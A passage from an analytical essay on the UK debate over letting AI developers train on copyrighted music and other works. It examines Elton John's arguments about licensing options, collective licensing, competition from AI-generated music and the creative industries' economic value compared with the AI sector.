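Collecting societies, which license music and collect royalties for their members, could do some of the work by opting out on members' behalf. In 2024–25 they represented more than 600,000 rights holders in the UK. Collective opt-outs would work well for established songwriters, provided that developers had to respect them. They would do less for beginners, who may not have joined a society.

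John's complaint that young artists cannot "fight big tech" applies to every option, including the opt-in he prefers. The Intellectual Property Enterprise Court has a small claims track for cases worth up to £10,000, where claimants do not need a lawyer but must still prove that they own the work and that the company copied it. Officials thought that the cost and time of litigation might deter individuals even under Option 1, which has stronger disclosure rules. An opt-out would probably make suing a little harder, since a songwriter might also have to prove that she had reserved her rights before the company copied the song.

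### Who gains from licensing

Opt-in licensing would spare young artists the paperwork of opting out, but they would not profit the most from it. According to the impact assessment, larger rights holders would probably gain more under Option 1 because they have bigger catalogues and more lawyers. Sellers of material that is hard to replace would also be in a stronger position than a beginner with a dozen easily replaced songs. Most reported deals so far are between large rights holders and large AI companies. The Association of Independent Music told the consultation that only "very few smaller AI developers" had approached independent labels.

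Some money does reach individuals. HarperCollins reportedly asked its authors for permission to license their books for AI training at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. It is often unclear whether other deals pay the people who made the work.

Someone else may make the decision for musicians who have a record deal. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that in June 2026 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers wrote a joint letter objecting to default participation in AI uses and to pressure to accept such uses without clear terms. The Council of Music Makers had already told the government that consent should not rest on "generic terms in old agreements".

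Collective licensing is more promising for individuals. Merlin, which represents independent labels, has agreements with the AI companies ElevenLabs and Udio. Apart from these, the UK had no collective licence for training generative AI in March 2026, although three organisations for authors and publishers were developing one. The record labels' trade body, the BPI, prefers direct deals and has argued that collective licences for recordings earn only a fraction as much. That may well be true for the owner of a famous catalogue, but a songwriter whom no AI company will ever contact would earn more from a collective licence than from direct deals.

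The payment schemes that would cover the most young artists would also give them the least control. UK law allows extended collective licensing, in which an approved body can license non-members' work unless they opt out. No such scheme is running, but one for AI could pay artists who had never signed up. It would treat their silence as permission, which is what John objects to. Performers already have a weaker right when a radio station plays their record. They cannot stop the broadcast, but the recording's owner owes them a share of the proceeds. The Musicians' Union and others suggested a similar right to payment for AI.

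### Competition from AI music

John's second claim is harder to assess. In January he said that new musicians were already struggling with the cost of touring, and MusicRadar's *We're the people, you're the Government. You're supposed to protect us* (2025) adds tiny streaming payments, the cost of living and Brexit. These problems have little to do with AI, and opt-in licensing would not solve them, but John argued only that AI would make matters worse. According to the impact assessment, freelancers and sole traders may be at greater risk of losing work to AI, but the assessment includes no estimate of what AI music has cost them.

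Licensing would not stop companies from making AI music. Udio has signed agreements with Universal and Warner after legal disputes with both, and a licensed generator can compete with human musicians as well as an unlicensed one. Some of the people whose songs were used to train it would be paid, but everyone who sells similar music would have to compete with it. Our unsigned songwriter could lose work to a model trained on a big label's catalogue and have no claim against anyone. Refusing to license her own songs would not protect her, because the developer could easily train the model without them.

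A licensing rule could still reduce the competition indirectly. If developers had to pay for all the music they used, some would charge more for their generators or not build them at all. Officials called the effect of UK copyright reform on AI's ability to replace human work "highly uncertain". They thought it could be particularly small under Option 3, which would not have applied to models trained abroad. If British law has so little influence on these models, the opt-out would not have diluted earnings by much either, which weakens John's case as well as the government's.

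Artists may also stop receiving licence fees. Hutiri and colleagues warn that once developers have trained a model on real songs, they can train later models on the music it generates. They propose checking artists' conditions each time a user requests music, as well as during training, so that artists could allow some uses and refuse others. The researchers work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns one of the largest record companies. Their system would need developers' cooperation, but it targets the generated music that competes with artists' work.

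John's remark that a machine "doesn't have a soul" does not support his fear that AI music will compete with artists for income. That fear makes sense only if listeners often can't tell AI music from human music or don't mind the difference. Most of those who answered the consultation's question on labelling supported labels on AI-generated music. Labels would help artists where listeners can't tell the difference, but not a young composer whose client just wants a cheap tune for an advertisement.

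## The creative industries' value to the UK economy

John himself makes the economic argument briefly and without figures. In his June 2025 statement, which RTÉ printed, he said he would not let the government forget "their promise to support our creative industries" and thanked peers for defending Britain's "world-beating artists, journalists, playwrights, designers and authors". The figures and most of the reasoning come from the three letters he co-signed.

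The signatories of the February letter, which The Beatles Bible reproduces, wrote that the creative industries contribute £126 billion a year and employ 2.4 million people. They called copyright one of the main reasons rights holders work in Britain, and said that without it the country would lose "its best growth opportunity". The May letter, quoted by Bloomberg, warned that Britain would lose "an immense growth opportunity" if artists gave their work away at the behest of "a handful of powerful overseas tech companies". The September letter, published by Complete Music Update, put the total at £127 billion and blamed "predominantly overseas tech companies".

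The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The creative industries are a large and growing part of the economy.
2. They live on copyright.
3. An exception for text and data mining would weaken copyright.
4. The gain would go mainly to overseas firms.
5. So the exception would harm the UK.

### What the totals contain

The letters' totals are close to the official figures for gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what a sector produces minus the value of the goods and services used to produce it. The Intellectual Property Office gave £124.8 billion in the consultation paper. The UK Government's *Industrial Strategy Creative Industries Sector Plan* of June 2025 gives £124 billion and the same 2.4 million jobs. The signatories cited no source for £126 billion or £127 billion, and the difference between those two figures is not evidence of growth.

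In March 2026 the government put the creative industries' value at £146 billion for 2024. Most of the increase came from a revision by the Office for National Statistics. According to the culture department (DCMS, 2026), the revision raised the industries' estimated growth between 2019 and 2023 from about 1.4% to about 14.4%. Estimated growth over the same period rose from 2.4% to 19.4% in software and computer services, and from 10.3% to 33.2% in advertising and marketing. The estimate for the cultural sector, which is closer to what John had in mind, went from a 4% fall to a 4% rise. The 2024 figure is provisional, so it will also change.

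The later figure is higher than the one the signatories cited, mostly because of software and advertising. Statisticians class an industry as creative if enough of its workers have creative occupations, and many software firms meet that test. According to the UK government's impact assessment, software and computer services, which include AI developers, make up £62 billion of the £146 billion, or 42%. Of the remaining £84 billion or so, advertising accounts for £24 billion, and film, television, radio and photography for another £24 billion. The other six subsectors, including music, publishing and architecture, account for roughly £36 billion.

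Creative PEC's *National statistics on the creative industries* puts the full total at 5.5% of the UK economy. The £84 billion that remains without software is a little over 3%. Removing all software excludes too much, since the category includes computer games and copyright protects software as well as songs. But the full total is a worse measure for John's argument, because it includes the output of some of the companies he was arguing against.

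The growth figures have the same problem. Between 2010 and 2024 the creative industries grew by 60.3% in real terms, against 24.3% for the whole economy. Bristol Creative Industries' *New funding and support for creative businesses, as data shows creative industries* (2026) reports that they grew by 4.6% in 2024, but software grew by 8.7%. DCMS puts the cultural sector's growth that year at 2.4%, still above the wider economy's 1%. The February letter's point about inward investment also depends heavily on software, which attracted over 70% of foreign investment projects in the creative industries between 2010 and 2023.

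The figure of 2.4 million workers comes from official employment estimates. According to The Creative Industries, an industry website, it includes software developers and IT staff. The website also puts self-employment at about 30% of the jobs, so the industries do not "employ" all of these workers in the strict sense.

Music accounts for a small part of the creative industries' economic value. UK Music's *This Is Music 2026* (2026) estimates that the industry contributed £8.4 billion in 2025, up 5.7% on the year before, with £5 billion in exports and the equivalent of 220,500 full-time jobs. UK Music is a trade body that campaigns against giving AI companies "a free pass". Its report attributes much of the growth to stadium tours by acts such as Oasis and Coldplay, which AI training does not directly threaten. The report also says that the incomes of music creators on average earnings fell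 behind inflation.

### From a large sector to a harmful exception

The government did not dispute that the creative industries need copyright, and its consultation paper said copyright "underpins our creative economy". But some of these industries depend on it more than others. A music publisher or film studio earns most of its income by licensing and selling protected works, and the bank Coutts accepts scripts as security for loans because copyright protects them. An advertising agency or an architect mostly earns fees from clients for new work. So even the £84 billion figure overstates how much income depends on copyright.

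The third premise is legally true, since an exception removes a right to refuse. The economic damage depends on how much income and investment would disappear. Officials expected a broad exception with no opt-out (Option 2) to have "some negative – albeit uncertain" effect on creative growth. They were unsure whether the opt-out plan (Option 3) would help or harm it. If many rights holders reserved their works and developers respected this, developers might buy more licences than they do now. If few rights holders reserved their works, developers would have a large stock of free material and less reason to pay for anything else.

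Economic theory offers the campaigners some support. The assessment cites a model by Yang and Zhang in which lenient copyright improves AI without discouraging creators when existing data is plentiful. In the same model, lenient copyright holds back later progress when data is scarce, because people create less. Goldberg and Lam likewise suggest that an overly permissive regime could reduce the supply of human work on which future models depend. If so, AI companies would eventually lose too. Neither result shows how large the effect would be in Britain.

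The licensing income at stake today is small. Officials counted about 14 major deals in 2024 for content from companies with a UK-based parent, and all the buyers were American. Even if British rights holders had received all £2.2 billion of worldwide revenue from AI training datasets, the sum would have equalled less than 3% of that £84 billion. The signatories could fairly answer that the market they were defending had barely started.

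The assessment partly supports John's side on the fourth premise. Officials wrote that a broad exception would mostly transfer licensing revenue from British rights holders to non-UK firms. That would be a loss to the country, whereas if a British AI firm stopped paying a British publisher, the money would stay in the UK. But the biggest overseas firms already train abroad, so a British exception would give them little they do not already take and would cost British artists less than the letters implied. The loss would be larger if foreign courts began to require licences after Britain had made them unnecessary.

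### The AI sector's totals

In 2024 the UK also had just under 6,000 AI firms, which employed about 86,000 people and contributed £12 billion to the economy, more than double the 2023 figure. Officials projected that the sector could contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030. The range is wide because they used a crude method, applying annual growth of 10% to 40% to the 2024 figure. Those are roughly the rates at which earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones spread.

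The largest figure is for the economic gains from AI use across the UK. Officials used estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to UK productivity growth. They calculated that this would be worth £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, but called the estimates "highly uncertain".

If past trends continue, the creative industries' annual output could be £60 billion higher in real terms by 2035. Before the statistical revision, the same method gave £40 billion. Neither forecast allows for the effect of AI.

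The economic case for an exception depends on how much it would change each sector, since no option would abolish either one. Comparing £146 billion with £12 billion, which favours the artists, doesn't measure that change, and nor does comparing £140 billion with £84 billion, which favours AI. The first comparison also counts some AI firms in both totals.

Small differences in an exception's effects could determine whether the UK gains or loses overall. Suppose an exception cut the output of the non-software creative industries by 1% and raised the benefit from AI adoption by 1%. The UK would lose about £840 million a year and gain between £550 million and £1.4 billion. If the creative loss were 2% instead, it would exceed the highest gain. These percentages are invented, but nobody has reliable ones. The impact assessment does not put a money value on the costs or benefits of any of the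 four options, or name a preferred option.

Officials ranked the options qualitatively. They thought a broad exception would help AI developers most and creative growth least. Compulsory licensing (Option 1) could increase creative income, but it might slow the growth of AI and, if developers withdrew leading models from the UK, hurt productivity across the economy. The opt-out plan would make Britain more attractive to AI developers than it is now, though less so than a broad exception would. This assessment conflicts with the February letter's claim that there is "no moral or economic argument" for the change.

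### The growth case for an exception

Onward, a centre-right think tank, argues in *Permission to Learn* that developers who train abroad to avoid UK law take skilled jobs and some of the demand for data centres with them. Small British firms that cannot afford to move fall behind foreign rivals who train on the same British material without paying. Onward also notes that software makes up over 40% of the creative industries' economic value and is the part most exposed to a loss of AI talent and investment.

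Onward doubts that artists would gain from a stricter rule. It argues that each work adds very little to a model, competition keeps prices low, and the cost of negotiating a licence would often exceed its value. It therefore prefers a broad exception, with a light version of the opt-out as second best.

The Tony Blair Institute, which has received large donations from the foundation of Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, backed the opt-out plan as "a good starting point". It argued that a medium-sized trading nation should concentrate on adopting technology quickly. It also expected competition to leave developers with little long-term profit from publicly available data. If that is right, much of the gain from free training material would reach users, including British ones, through cheaper services, and the letters were wrong about who benefits. But this is a forecast about a young market,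 and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers would invest heavily in Britain for access to the same data.

Both think tanks note that creative industries continue to thrive in countries with looser rules, such as Japan and the United States. This is weak evidence against the letters' warnings of devastation, because generative AI is recent and those industries might have grown faster without it.

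Onward quotes an estimate by the Centre for British Progress, another think tank, that losing out on the benefits of AI could cost Britain £106 billion to £175 billion by 2035, while only £8.3 billion of the creative sector is plausibly at risk from training on the open web. The first figure is the cost of missing out on AI, not the cost of keeping current copyright law. The second is almost as much as the whole British music industry produces, though it may look small next to £146 billion. The Centre's Julia Willemyns also estimated that the opt-out plan would cost at least £29.9 billion over five years, because developers would still find it cheaper to train elsewhere. If she is right, the plan John opposed would not have achieved its own aims.

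Much of the survey evidence comes from organisations with an interest in the outcome. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members largely support a text and data mining (TDM) exception, commissioned a poll of 500 people working in or investing in UK AI. Three-quarters said that failing to introduce an exception would signal that the UK was less competitive. Microsoft commissioned research from the consultancy Public First, which found that 19% of UK firms already do some form of TDM, and that 39% of those saw legal risk as a barrier to using more AI. Officials could not tell how much of that risk came from copyright. It is similarly unclear how much copyright contributed to the delayed launches that nearly 60% of British and EU developers reported in a survey by ACT, a trade body for small technology firms.

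Studies comparing countries provide slightly better evidence. American academics found that technology and hardware firms spent 5.25% more on research and development in countries with "fair use" rules, which let courts allow some unlicensed copying. The CCIA found more AI investment in countries with flexible copyright. But these countries may differ in many other ways, and the government warned that the CCIA's result did not show cause and effect.

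### One barrier among several

British companies produced about 11% of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. Officials thought copyright was probably part of the reason, but also mentioned energy costs and a shortage of computing power. Onward itself says that Britain has the highest industrial electricity prices in the developed world and planning rules that delay data centres. A copyright exception would change neither. About a third of UK AI start-ups have considered relocating, and they cited funding or access to a larger market more often than regulation.

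Copyright seems to matter even less to businesses that only use AI. In official survey data, around 1% of firms said copyright-related legal risk was stopping or delaying their adoption of AI. In another government survey, the main obstacles were that firms saw no need for AI or lacked the skills. The share of businesses using AI rose from 16% to 25% during 2025 with no change in the law. It reached 43% among creative businesses, though only 12% in music, performing and visual arts. So most of the projected £55 billion to £140 billion would probably arrive with or without an exception.

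The argument that a copyright exception would increase growth is more convincing for firms that adapt models or build small ones for particular tasks. About 22% of businesses that use AI have developed some of it in-house, and a small British company may find it hard to move that work abroad. An exception could save such a company legal fees and give it more data. Officials admitted they needed more evidence on how many of these firms copyright holds back.

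Britain would have to weigh those savings against the licence fees it gave up, most of which now come from American companies. How the two compare is still a matter of opinion, and think tanks that the government describes as independent disagree. The Centre for British Progress predicts that compulsory licensing would badly damage AI adoption, while the Social Market Foundation expects adoption to "continue apace" whatever Britain decides about copyright. The government has commissioned research to help quantify the effects.
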